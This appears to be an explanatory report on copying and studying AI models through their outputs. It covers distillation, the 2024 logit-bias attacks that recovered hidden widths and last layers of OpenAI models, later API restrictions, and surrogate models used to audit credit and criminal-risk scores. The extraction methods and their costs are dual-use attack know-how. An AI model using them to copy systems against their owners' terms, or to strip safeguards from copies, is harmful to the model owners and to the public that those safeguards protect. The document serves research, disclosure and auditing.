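# Copying and studying AI models through their outputs: outside scrutiny and the spread of capabilities

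## How a model can be studied or copied through its answers

Model extraction means using an AI model's answers to recover its internal numbers or to build a second model that behaves like it. Distillation, a closely related practice, trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Anyone who can send a model questions and read the replies can collect the raw material for both without breaking into a company's computers. Such exchanges are also the main way outsiders can test a company's claims about its product. By 2026 the subject had become a national security policy issue. In September, MeriTalk reported, US agencies accused six companies in China of extracting the abilities of American models through millions of exchanges.

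### What an outsider can see

A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (about 100,000 for GPT-4). It converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token, usually at random according to those probabilities. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation. The scores depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training.

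Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models, run them and examine their internals. The weights of a closed model stay on its owner's servers. Customers use it through a chat window or an API, which lets programs send questions and receive answers and is usually priced per token.

APIs differ in how much they return beyond the answer itself, which matters a great deal to anyone trying to copy a model. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, list the possibilities for image classifiers, models that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. From least to most informative, the API can return: only the top class, that class with the model's confidence in it, confidences for the top few classes, confidences for all classes, or the raw logits. For a language model, the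 least informative output is plain text. Some APIs have also returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, though Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, knew of no commercial service that returned every logit.

Newer models write out their working before they answer, often at length. This text is called the reasoning trace, and a model's owner may prefer to withhold it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) calls it "protected reasoning" and warns that it can reveal information missing from the final answer. Providers often show customers only a summary of the trace, or nothing.

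### Four uses of a query

The simplest use of a model's answers is to measure its behaviour. A tester sends prompts and counts errors, refusals, or cases where the advice changes with the name of the person asking. This requires only the model's text output, and the number of prompts depends on the precision the tester wants. A failure rate measured on 1,000 prompts has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points either way. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, Hasan (2026) compared pairs of models on 5,000 prompts in ten categories, from coding to requests near the edge of what a model should refuse. A single researcher can run a test of that size.

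Some of a model's internal numbers can be recovered from its outputs by a method much like solving equations. The last step inside a language model multiplies a list of internal values by a large matrix of weights to get the logits, and the length of that list is the model's hidden width. Because the list is far shorter than the vocabulary, the logits for different prompts cannot vary independently. An outsider who collects complete sets of logits, slightly more of them than the hidden width, can calculate the width and also the matrix, up to a change of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues rebuilt complete logits from the limited probabilities that OpenAI's API then returned, and recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They estimated that doing the same for the larger gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. The recovered weights were very accurate, but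 they covered only one layer of a deep network, and the method needed an API that returned more than text.

A surrogate model is a copy that someone trains to study the original. The researcher collects examples, asks the original for its answer to each, trains a new model on the pairs and then examines the new model, whose weights are available to inspect. This can take few queries. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The original classified 95.75% of the test images correctly. With a large stock of unlabelled photographs, their copy reached 87.98% after 250 queries and 93.29% after 4,000. They designed the method with theft in mind, but they also describe a second motive, reconnaissance, in which an attacker practises on the copy before turning to the original. An auditor can use the same procedure to look for bias.

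Training a student model to use or sell takes more data than testing a model's behaviour. According to course slides by Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, the training set for Stanford's Alpaca (2023) had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3 (2025) had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns ranging from 150,000 to 13 million exchanges. Text access is enough, but the copier must also pay for the computing power to train the student, which a behaviour test does not require. The teacher's answers, however, are computed on somebody else's chips. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026), Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, attractive to laboratories that have money but cannot buy enough processors.

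*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Gong and Li, 2025) classifies attacks by what the attacker obtains (the model's functionality, its training data or its hidden prompts) rather than by purpose. Under this scheme, an auditor's surrogate and a competitor's product belong to the same category.

### Distillation in its original form

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, all at Google, wanted to shrink models rather than take other people's. The most accurate systems of the time were often ensembles, which average the predictions of several models, and these needed too much computation to run for large numbers of users. The paper starts from the idea that a trained model's probabilities for wrong answers hold a good part of what it has learned. Given a picture of a BMW, a classifier assigns "garbage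 truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it assigns "carrot". A smaller model trained only on the label "BMW" does not get this information about the wrong answers.

Tiny probabilities have little influence on training, so the method first flattens the teacher's distribution. It divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before converting logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

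Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ is its probability. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher T brings them closer together. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens.

| Next token | Teacher's logit | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 3 | Student's logit | Student, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 95.0% | 66.5% | 6 | 66.5% |
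| Sydney | 3 | 4.7% | 24.5% | 0 | 9.0% |
| banana | 0 | 0.2% | 9.0% | 3 | 24.5% |

This student already favours the right answer exactly as strongly as the teacher does, but it has the two wrong answers the wrong way round. Training corrects it by lowering a loss, a number that grows with the student's distance from its targets. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, write the loss as a weighted sum, which in words comes to:

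loss = α × H(correct answer, student at T = 1) + (1 − α) × T² × H(teacher at T, student at T)

H is the cross-entropy, which is the negative sum, over all tokens, of the target probability times the natural logarithm of the student's probability. The weight α sets how much the known correct answer counts, and Hinton and colleagues usually got their best results with a low α. Raising the temperature shrinks the corrections from the teacher's part of the loss, so they included the factor T² to restore the balance.

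With α = 0.1 and T = 3, the first part of this student's loss is 0.1 × 0.051, since −ln 0.950 = 0.051. The second part is 0.9 × 9 × 0.987, and the total is 8.00. A student with the teacher's own logits would have a loss of 6.75, the lowest the second part allows. This minimum is above zero because cross-entropy includes the spread of the teacher's own probabilities. The difference between the two losses comes entirely from Sydney and the banana. The correction to Sydney's logit depends on the gap between the teacher's probability and the student's, which is 15.5 percentage points at T = 3 and would be only 4.5 at T = 1.

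The effect was large on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A big network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the big one's outputs at a temperature of 20. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they adjusted one number that controlled how readily it answered "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the big network's outputs on images of other digits. Outputs can therefore pass on an ability that none of the training examples demonstrates.

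### What the word covers now

The 2015 method needs the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which commercial APIs do not provide, according to Interconnects. "Distillation" now commonly means training a weaker model on a stronger one's output. The developer sends prompts to the stronger model, stores its replies, and trains the student to give each token in those replies a higher probability. *SODA* (2026) describes this as the standard baseline when a provider returns only text.

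A text reply reveals less about a model than its output probabilities do. The reply "Canberra" to the question about Australia doesn't show that "Sydney" was a more likely answer than "banana". Someone copying the model could ask the same question 1,000 times at T = 1 and expect "Sydney" about 47 times and "banana" about twice. Repeated sampling therefore recovers some of the information the API withholds, but it costs 1,000 times as much as a single query.

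Reasoning traces make up for part of the loss by showing how the teacher reaches an answer. They also make the training examples much longer. The figures in Lambert's slides work out to about 190 tokens per prompt for Alpaca and over 8,000 for OpenThoughts 3, a collection of worked reasoning. Hiding the traces gives the owner only partial protection. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes a test with GPT-5.6-Luna, a closed model that shows answers but no traces. A separate model wrote a plausible line of reasoning for each visible answer. A student trained on both the invented reasoning and the answers scored 8.93 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than one trained on the answers alone, and 6.40 points higher on the harder MATH-500.

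The teacher can also serve as a grader. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which the student writes several answers to a prompt and learns from feedback derived from the teacher's text. This feedback addresses mistakes the student actually makes, but how much it helps in practice is disputed. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, counts judging among the current forms of distillation. The writer Ben Thompson argues that this kind of distillation is becoming more important to models' performance. Lambert, answering Thompson in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026), objects that graders are messy to work with and that the strongest models are too expensive to use this way. Lambert thinks the main benefit comes earlier, when a developer introduces a new skill with perhaps a million good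 examples, and adds that the best teacher is often a smaller model than one would expect.

None of this is illicit in itself. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and AI companies routinely make their cheaper models by distilling their larger ones. Distillation is unauthorised when the teacher model's owner forbids it, usually in its terms of service. Companies tend to call this a "distillation attack", and official US texts use the term "adversarial distillation".

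### Fidelity and accuracy

A copy can be judged by its task accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly, or by its fidelity, the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. Jagielski and colleagues treat these as separate goals that conflict whenever the original makes mistakes.

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a copy that repeats all 100 answers, including the 40 mistakes, has 100% fidelity to the original and 60% accuracy. A copy that answers every question correctly has 100% accuracy but only 60% fidelity, because it matches the original on 60 answers. The second copy is a more useful product, but it can't show an auditor where the original goes wrong because it doesn't reproduce the original's mistakes.

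A high agreement score can also mislead. Two models that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of questions, even if they are unrelated. Stanton and colleagues check for this by distilling a second student from an independent teacher. If that student agrees with the first teacher as often as the first student does, the agreement reflects general competence rather than copying.

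Trained copies tend to fall short on fidelity, or how often they give the same answers as the original. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on a task of recognising clothes in small pictures, under conditions that favoured copying, including use of the original's exact training set. Their copies still agreed with the original on only about 93% of ordinary test images and 67% of images altered to cause mistakes. Chance is part of the reason. Training starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. With larger image models, Stanton and colleagues found copies that were more accurate than the originals, which is possible only if their answers differ. Adding more training images in that experiment raised the copies' fidelity but lowered their accuracy.

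Language models show a similar pattern. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled open-weight models and tested them on reasoning tasks. Distillation raised the average scores of the smallest students by up to 10%, but agreement with the teacher was a poor guide to which students did well. On one arithmetic test, students that agreed more with the teacher tended to score lower (a rank correlation of −0.63). Hasan asked a judge model to identify the teacher's reply in a pair. Distillation cut the judge's edge over guessing from 0.158 to 0.081 for one family of models, and the remaining differences were largely in style and format, in answers to technical questions, and in answers to slightly altered prompts. This evidence suggests that distillation is better at producing a capable student than a faithful one,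 so a surrogate needs a fidelity check before anyone uses it to draw conclusions about the original.

### The conflict over access

Outsiders who want to check a company's claims about a closed model must rely mostly on queries, and they may need thousands of similar ones to get a reliable figure. Those queries can look like an attempt to copy the model. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that distillers used at scale, a request for careful data analysis with complete reasoning. It concedes that the prompt may seem benign on its own, but says that repeating it tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts reveals distillation. Anthropic's case for stopping such traffic is partly about safety. Its models are trained and filtered to keep them from helping with serious harm such as biological weapons, and a student model trained on their answers can acquire their abilities without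 those safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) repeats the point that distillers copy capabilities without building safeguards in proportion. The worry is reasonable, though it comes from a company with a product to protect, and Sokhansanj argues that nobody yet knows how much distillation contributes to the danger. He wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to measure whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities, whether the student keeps or loses the safeguards, and whether open-weight models already offer the same help.

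## Recovering hidden parts of OpenAI and Google models in 2024

In March 2024, two research teams published ways to calculate numbers that AI companies kept secret, using only the companies' paid APIs. Both teams relied on the fact that an exact numerical answer from a model is an equation in its weights, and that anyone with enough equations can solve them. Researchers had already exploited this fact against much smaller models.

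### Solving for a small model

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, examined cloud services from Amazon, Google, BigML and others. Customers uploaded data, the service trained a model on it, and some services let the customer charge other people for predictions. A common choice of model was logistic regression, which turns a list of input numbers into a probability. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant b to get a score s, and converts s into a number between 0 and 1. With two inputs:

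s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The second step is reversible, because s = ln(p / (1 − p)). Someone who sees the exact probability can therefore calculate s, which leaves a linear equation. A model with d inputs has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 queries are enough, provided that none of the equations follows from the others.

Take a spam filter whose two inputs are the number of links in a message and the number of words in capitals. An outsider sends three messages:

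| Links (x₁) | Words in capitals (x₂) | Probability returned | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1192 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5000 | 0 |

The first row gives b = −2. The second gives w₁ + b = −1, so w₁ = 1, and the third gives w₂ = 2. The outsider can now compute the filter's answer to any message without paying for it. For example, a message with two links and one capitalised word has s = 2 and a spam probability of 0.8808. If the service had returned just "spam" or "not spam", the first query would have shown only that b is negative.

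Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to extract two-class logistic regression models, and never more than 113, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The amount of training data made no difference. On Amazon's live service, they used 650 queries over 70 seconds to copy a model that recognised handwritten digits, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. They attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts, and informed the affected companies in February 2016. Withholding the probabilities would have helped only partly. The team still built copies from the predicted labels alone that matched the originals on more than 99% of inputs, though this took up to 100 times as many queries.

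The same approach worked on a small neural network with 2,225 unknown weights, but it does not work on language models, which have billions of weights in dozens of layers. Their inputs are also tokens, which an attacker can't adjust by small amounts like ordinary numbers.

### Why the answers reveal the width

Carlini and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by starting at the other end of the network, with the matrix that turns a short list of hidden values into logits. Imagine a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden width of two. Its matrix, W, has one row for each token: (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B, (1, 1) for C and (1, −1) for D. Three prompts produce these logits:

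| Prompt | Hidden values (not visible) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

An outsider sees only the four columns on the right. The third row equals four times the second row minus the first, so it adds no new information. More prompts wouldn't add any either, because W produces every row from two hidden values. A table's rank is the number of independent rows it has, and here it stays at two, the hidden width.

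Real logits contain rounding errors, which make every row look slightly independent of the others. The attacker therefore calculates the table's singular values, which measure how much each independent pattern contributes to it. For the table above they are 5.20, 2.45 and 0. If the API had returned the last logit as 3.01 instead of 3, the third value would be about 0.001, still about 1,800 times smaller than the second. The attacker looks for the sharpest drop between one singular value and the next, and counts the values before it.

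Carlini and colleagues first tried this on open-weight models, where they could check the answer. For Pythia 1.4B, whose width is 2,048, the number of sizeable singular values grew with each query until it reached 2,048. The method's estimate was within one of the true width for five of the six models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, because the method finds the width that a model uses, and GPT-2 Small barely uses 11 of its dimensions.

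The same calculation yields the matrix W, but only up to an unknown linear transformation. In the toy model, doubling the first number in every row of W and halving the first hidden value for every prompt leaves every logit unchanged. For example, token C's row becomes (2, 1) and prompt 1's hidden values become (1, 1), so the logit is still 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. In general, an attacker recovers W multiplied by some invertible matrix G that can't be determined from the outputs. The team proved that no set of queries can recover W exactly in a standard language model.

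### Getting logits out of OpenAI's API

To rebuild the complete set of logits, the team combined two features of OpenAI's API. The API returned log probabilities (the natural logarithms of the probabilities) for the five most likely tokens, and it accepted a "logit bias", a number that the customer could add to any token's logit. Developers use this setting to ban words or to force a model to choose from a fixed list. An attacker can use it to raise an unlikely token into the top five, so that the API returns that token's log probability.

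Suppose the teacher has the logits from the Australian example (6 for "Canberra", 3 for "Sydney" and 0 for "banana") and the attacker adds a bias of 10 to "banana". The API then returns a log probability of −0.019 for "banana" and −4.019 for "Canberra". The difference is 4, and subtracting the bias of 10 gives −6, so the logit of "banana" is 6 below that of "Canberra". Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the attacker can learn only these differences and needs nothing more. Each query can handle four new tokens beside the reference token, so a complete set of logits for one prompt takes about 25,000 queries when the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens.

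Finding the width alone is cheaper, because the attacker needs logits for only slightly more tokens than the width. The team reported these results for five OpenAI models:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
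| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right. It also helped the team compare the recovered matrices for ada and babbage with the real ones. After the best linear alignment, the typical error was below 0.0007. The costs for the other three models are estimates because the team chose not to extract those weights.

### Permission and disclosure

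The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, had OpenAI's approval before they extracted anything. Google's PaLM-2 had the same weakness, but the published extractions cover only OpenAI's models, the only production models the team had advance permission to extract from. At OpenAI's request they withheld the widths of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models, and they deleted the data. They later found a way to tell from a model's logits which of two common normalisation methods it uses. They could apply it to ada and babbage but, because of the deletion, not to GPT-3.5.

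Carlini and colleagues say they had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. They built a working version in November and notified every vulnerable service they knew of in December. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day waiting period, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out afterwards. Security researchers usually handle software flaws this way, and the process went smoothly. It also depended on a company's agreement, and proposals for a legal safe harbour aim to protect researchers who don't get it.

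### One layer is not a copy

The last layer is a small part of a language model. In LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model with a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 4,096, it holds 131 million of roughly 7 billion weights, or less than 2%. The other layers do most of the computation, turning a prompt into hidden values. Someone who knew the toy model's W perfectly would still not know why prompt 1 leads to (2, 1).

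The method can't simply be extended to the previous layer, because it relies on the last step being linear, and the earlier layers contain non-linear operations that destroy the pattern. Carlini and colleagues wrote "Probably not" in answer to whether their attack could extend to a whole model, and they saw no immediate practical consequence of learning the one layer. Distillation remains far more useful to someone who wants a working product.

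### The case for leaving the leak open

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found much the same leak. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 complete outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. The singular values of these outputs dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, but the researchers estimated the model's width at about 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two and corrupted outputs could have inflated the count. They published this estimate, while the other team had agreed to withhold this kind of figure.

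That last step is doubtful because model widths aren't always powers of two. The width of babbage-002 is 1,536, and some LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. A width of 4,608, nine times 512, would fit the raw measurement without assuming that any outputs were corrupted. The further suggestion that the model had around 7 billion active weights depends on the 4,096 figure, so it is even more doubtful.

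The more original part of the paper concerns what customers could do with the leak. In the toy model, every response obeys two rules: the logit of C equals A plus B, and the logit of D equals A minus B. These rules come from W alone, so they work as a signature. If the provider adds a hidden instruction to every prompt, the hidden values change and so do the logits, but the rules still hold. If the provider retrains the whole model, W changes and the rules break. Finlayson and colleagues set out how a customer could read the evidence:

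| Logits for a fixed prompt | Rules that the logits obey | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Changed | Same | New hidden prompt, or training that left the last layer alone |
| Changed | Slightly changed, in a few directions | A cheap form of fine-tuning known as LoRA |
| Changed | Changed | Full retraining |

The signature can distinguish between versions of the same model. Pythia's developers published snapshots of their models from different points in training, and an output from one snapshot matched that snapshot's signature but not those of the snapshots just before and after it. The same test could expose a company that sells access to someone else's open-weight model in breach of the model's licence, although a little fine-tuning would evade it.

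The team therefore concluded that providers did not need to change their APIs. They described the leak as a feature that builds trust, and argued that knowing a model's width does not let a competitor reconstruct the last layer in full or improve its own model. Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a vulnerability and proposed defences. They took the success of their attack as a warning that small design choices in an API affect its security and that stronger attacks would probably follow.

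The two teams disagree less about the harm than these labels suggest, since neither could identify any immediate damage from exposing one layer. They differ mainly on how to weigh attacks that nobody has yet found against checks that customers could run immediately. Neither side had much evidence. The auditing tests in the 2024 paper used open-weight models, and the team did not catch a commercial provider making an unannounced change. OpenAI's request to keep two widths private, though, suggests that the company saw some competitive value in them.

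One proposed defence shows how protecting a model can conflict with auditing it. A provider can pad the last layer with small random components so that the model appears wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues did this to GPT-2 Small, making it appear 1,024 wide instead of 768. A customer who measured the width of such a model would get whatever number the provider had chosen.

### How the APIs changed

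Google and OpenAI both limited the combination of logit bias with log probabilities. On 3 March 2024, a user reported in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that a bias still influenced which token the model picked but no longer altered the log probabilities that the API returned. A second thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, noted that customers could now see the top 20 log probabilities instead of the top five. OpenAI's help page still documents the bias setting, which ranges from −100 to 100.

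The change made the attack take more queries but did not prevent it. An attacker can raise a token's bias step by step until the model outputs that token, then infer the logit from the bias required. The best version of this approach needs 3.7 queries per logit, up from a quarter of a query. Finlayson and colleagues add that the extra queries fall mainly on the first person to do it. Once someone has worked out and published a model's rules, anyone else can measure the logits of only as many tokens as the model is wide and calculate the rest.

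Legitimate users also lost a convenient way to see how much probability a model gives each option in a multiple-choice question. The forum user had been doing this by using the bias to restrict the returned log probabilities to a chosen set of tokens. Auditors lost the cheap way to get complete logits, which had also been the easiest way to check a signature. Anthropic's customers had never had either method, because its API did not offer a logit bias and so was not open to the attack.

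Access to log probabilities has narrowed further since, although accounts differ on how far. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta wrote in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering them, and only for a handful of models. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found them more widely available in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned log probabilities, including all of xAI's available models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series. A developer on Google's forum reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had stopped working for previews of two Gemini models, with an error message that it was unsupported.

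### What outsiders could still recover by 2026

A model's size can still be estimated, though only roughly and at great expense. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an API that returns only the log probability of the token the model picks and doesn't let users bias the model towards particular tokens. Its method, NightVision, uses 20,000 prompts, each made of five random characters such as emoji or Braille, and sends each prompt up to a million times. Nonsense prompts make a model spread its probability over many tokens, so repeated sampling uncovers a large part of the vocabulary. NightVision then keeps only the tokens that appeared for every prompt it retains, and examines the singular values of the resulting table of log probabilities.

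Across 32 open-weight models, the estimated width was wrong by 23% on average, and exactly right for four. The team also estimated depth and total size by timing the models' responses to long prompts, since response time grows with the number of layers. The average errors were about 53% for models above 3 billion weights. Reaching a width estimate within 30% took 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack. A typical run needs about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million. Ellis and colleagues conclude that current APIs don't fully hide a model's architecture. That is true of the models they tested, which had at most 30 billion weights, but they did not try the method on a closed commercial model.

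Estimating a model's size from its text output alone may be more practical. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) does this by testing how many obscure facts a model gets right. Its 1,400 questions have answers that nobody could deduce, such as the exact year a little-known organisation was founded. A model needs more weights to store more of these facts, and the paper calibrates its estimates on open-weight models of known size. Because the method measures memorisation, a developer could presumably make a small model look bigger by training it on an unusual number of obscure facts.

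Where an API still returns log probabilities, they also contain information about individual requests. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) prove in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* that a model's full output probabilities determine its final hidden values, up to a linear transformation. The toy model is a simple case, because the logits of A and B are its hidden values. The team uses this result to reconstruct hidden prompts from a model's outputs. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that even the 20 highest logits can be used to predict, with better than chance accuracy, features of the input that the question was not about.

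Recovering the last layer more precisely has proved impractical for large models. Most language models rescale their hidden values to a fixed length just before multiplying them by W, so the values lie on a sphere, which W stretches into an ellipsoid. Someone who found the exact ellipsoid would know W up to a rotation, which leaves about half as many numbers undetermined as before. Finlayson and colleagues found the ellipsoid in a 2025 paper for a model with 1 million weights and a width of 64. The queries alone would cost more than $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights. They roughly extrapolate that solving the equations for the larger model would take thousands of years.

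They base another accountability proposal on this difficulty. A provider would deposit its ellipsoid with a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied having produced it, the third party could check whether the answer's log probabilities lay on the ellipsoid, since almost nobody else could have forged them. The scheme would need the provider's cooperation and an API that returns log probabilities.

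Detecting changes to a model has become cheaper than it was in 2024, though less informative. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and compare the average log probabilities over time. In tests on open-weight models, this could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two rival methods. They monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months. Their findings included nine likely changes among the 14 endpoints they followed at the hosting company Fireworks. Unlike the 2024 signature, the test can't distinguish a retrained model from a new hidden prompt or a change of hardware.

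*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider can advertise a large model and secretly answer some requests with a smaller one. Customers who receive only text can still test for this substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual replies that the advertised model would be unlikely to produce under any settings. When a provider swapped 10% of the replies, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trial conditions. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. The trials used versions of Qwen and Gemma, whose weights are public. The test requires the probabilities that the advertised model assigns to each reply, which customers of a closed model can't compute.

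## Training a copy to audit the original: credit and criminal-risk scores

Tests for substitution can catch a company serving the wrong model, but they don't explain how the right one reaches its decisions. To study that, an auditor can train a surrogate, a copy of the model simple enough for a person to read. In *Distill-and-Compare* (2017), Tan, Caruana and colleagues tried this on risk scores, which lenders use to predict who will default and courts and police use to predict crime.

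Companies that sell risk scores often don't let outsiders submit invented cases, as an API customer could, so an auditor works from a table of past cases. It lists some facts about each person, the score that person received and what happened afterwards. ProPublica, a news organisation, obtained such data through a public records request to Broward County, Florida. The scores came from COMPAS, a commercial product that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending.

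### Two models from one table

Tan and colleagues train two models on the same inputs. The mimic model predicts the secret score, and the outcome model predicts what happened, such as whether the borrower defaulted. Both are generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of inputs. They are easier to compare than two neural networks because an auditor can subtract one model's age curve from the other's and see at which ages the score assigns more risk than the outcomes justify.

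Suppose a lender's score is meant to equal the percentage chance of default, and the auditor knows two things about each borrower:

| Missed a payment before | Rents | Average score | Defaults per 100 borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | 10 |
| No | Yes | 20 | 12 |
| Yes | No | 30 | 30 |
| Yes | Yes | 40 | 32 |

The two models that fit this table are:

score = 10 + 20 × missed + 10 × rents

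defaults = 10 + 20 × missed + 2 × rents

The score and actual default rates agree about missed payments. But the score is 10 points higher for renters, who default only 2 points more often, so it appears to overstate their risk by 8 points.

Real scores may need rescaling first. Chicago's police used a 500-point score to predict who would be involved in a shooting. The relationship between the score and actual risk was nearly flat below about 350, then steep. The team rescaled the score to make this relationship linear, because otherwise the comparison would have reflected the uneven scale as well as the model's judgements.

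### What the copies found

Tan and colleagues applied the method to four scores. The typical error here is the root mean square difference between the copy's prediction and the real score.

| Score | Scale | Copy's typical error | Error as a share of the scale | Evidence of missing inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-Frisk | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0% | None |
| Chicago Police | 0–500 | 17.2 | 3% | Little |
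| Lending Club | 2–36 | 2.60 | 8% | None |
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.01 | 22% | Yes |

The first two scores served as checks on the method. Other researchers had published the Stop-and-Frisk formula, which estimates whether someone stopped by New York police has a weapon. It adds 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point for each of two others. Given 40 possible inputs and 126,457 stops, the mimic model recovered those three numbers and gave every other input zero. Chicago's police had released 16 facts about each person and said that their model used eight of them. The mimic model used only those eight, which did not include race or sex.

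Lending Club arranged loans between individuals online. Among its loans from 2007 to 2011, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the American housing crisis, than later. This change was much weaker in the company's scores than in the actual defaults. Tan and colleagues suggest that Lending Club may have updated its model slowly. The comparison puts the company at a disadvantage, though, because the outcome model learned from defaults that had not yet happened when Lending Club scored the loans.

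For COMPAS, the two models treated the number of previous offences in much the same way. They differed on race. The score rated African Americans as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the recorded outcomes justified. It also overstated the risk for women and understated it for 18- and 19-year-olds. Some of these differences depend on small groups, since only 3% of people in the data were aged 18 to 20. The paper acknowledges that the outcomes may also be biased because of historical discrimination against African Americans.

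### When the auditor lacks an input

The COMPAS copy was also by far the least faithful of the four, and the lending example shows why that matters. Suppose the lender's formula ignores renting and instead adds 20 points for a low income, but the auditor's table doesn't record income. Suppose also that half of the renters and none of the owners have low incomes. Every average in the table stays the same, so the mimic model still adds 10 points for renting. It gets the average renter's score right but the formula wrong, and its score for each individual renter is 10 points too high or too low.

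Tan and colleagues devised a test for this problem. If a missing input affects the score and also helps to predict the outcome, the mimic model and the outcome model should tend to make errors on the same people. For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13. For the other three scores, the correlation was close to zero. Adding 3,000 people to the mimic model's training set reduced its error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and more flexible models did no better.

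The test can't detect a missing input that affects the score but doesn't predict the outcome. An auditor looking for unfairness would especially want to find such an input, because it raises some people's scores for no good reason.

Even with all the inputs, the auditor may not be able to tell how the model uses them. If every renter in the table had a low income and every owner a high one, the auditor could fit the scores equally well by adding 10 points for renting, 10 for low income, or 5 for each. With access to an API, the auditor could request a score for an invented renter with a high income and rule out at least two of the three formulas, but this test isn't possible with only a table of past cases.

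### The dispute over COMPAS

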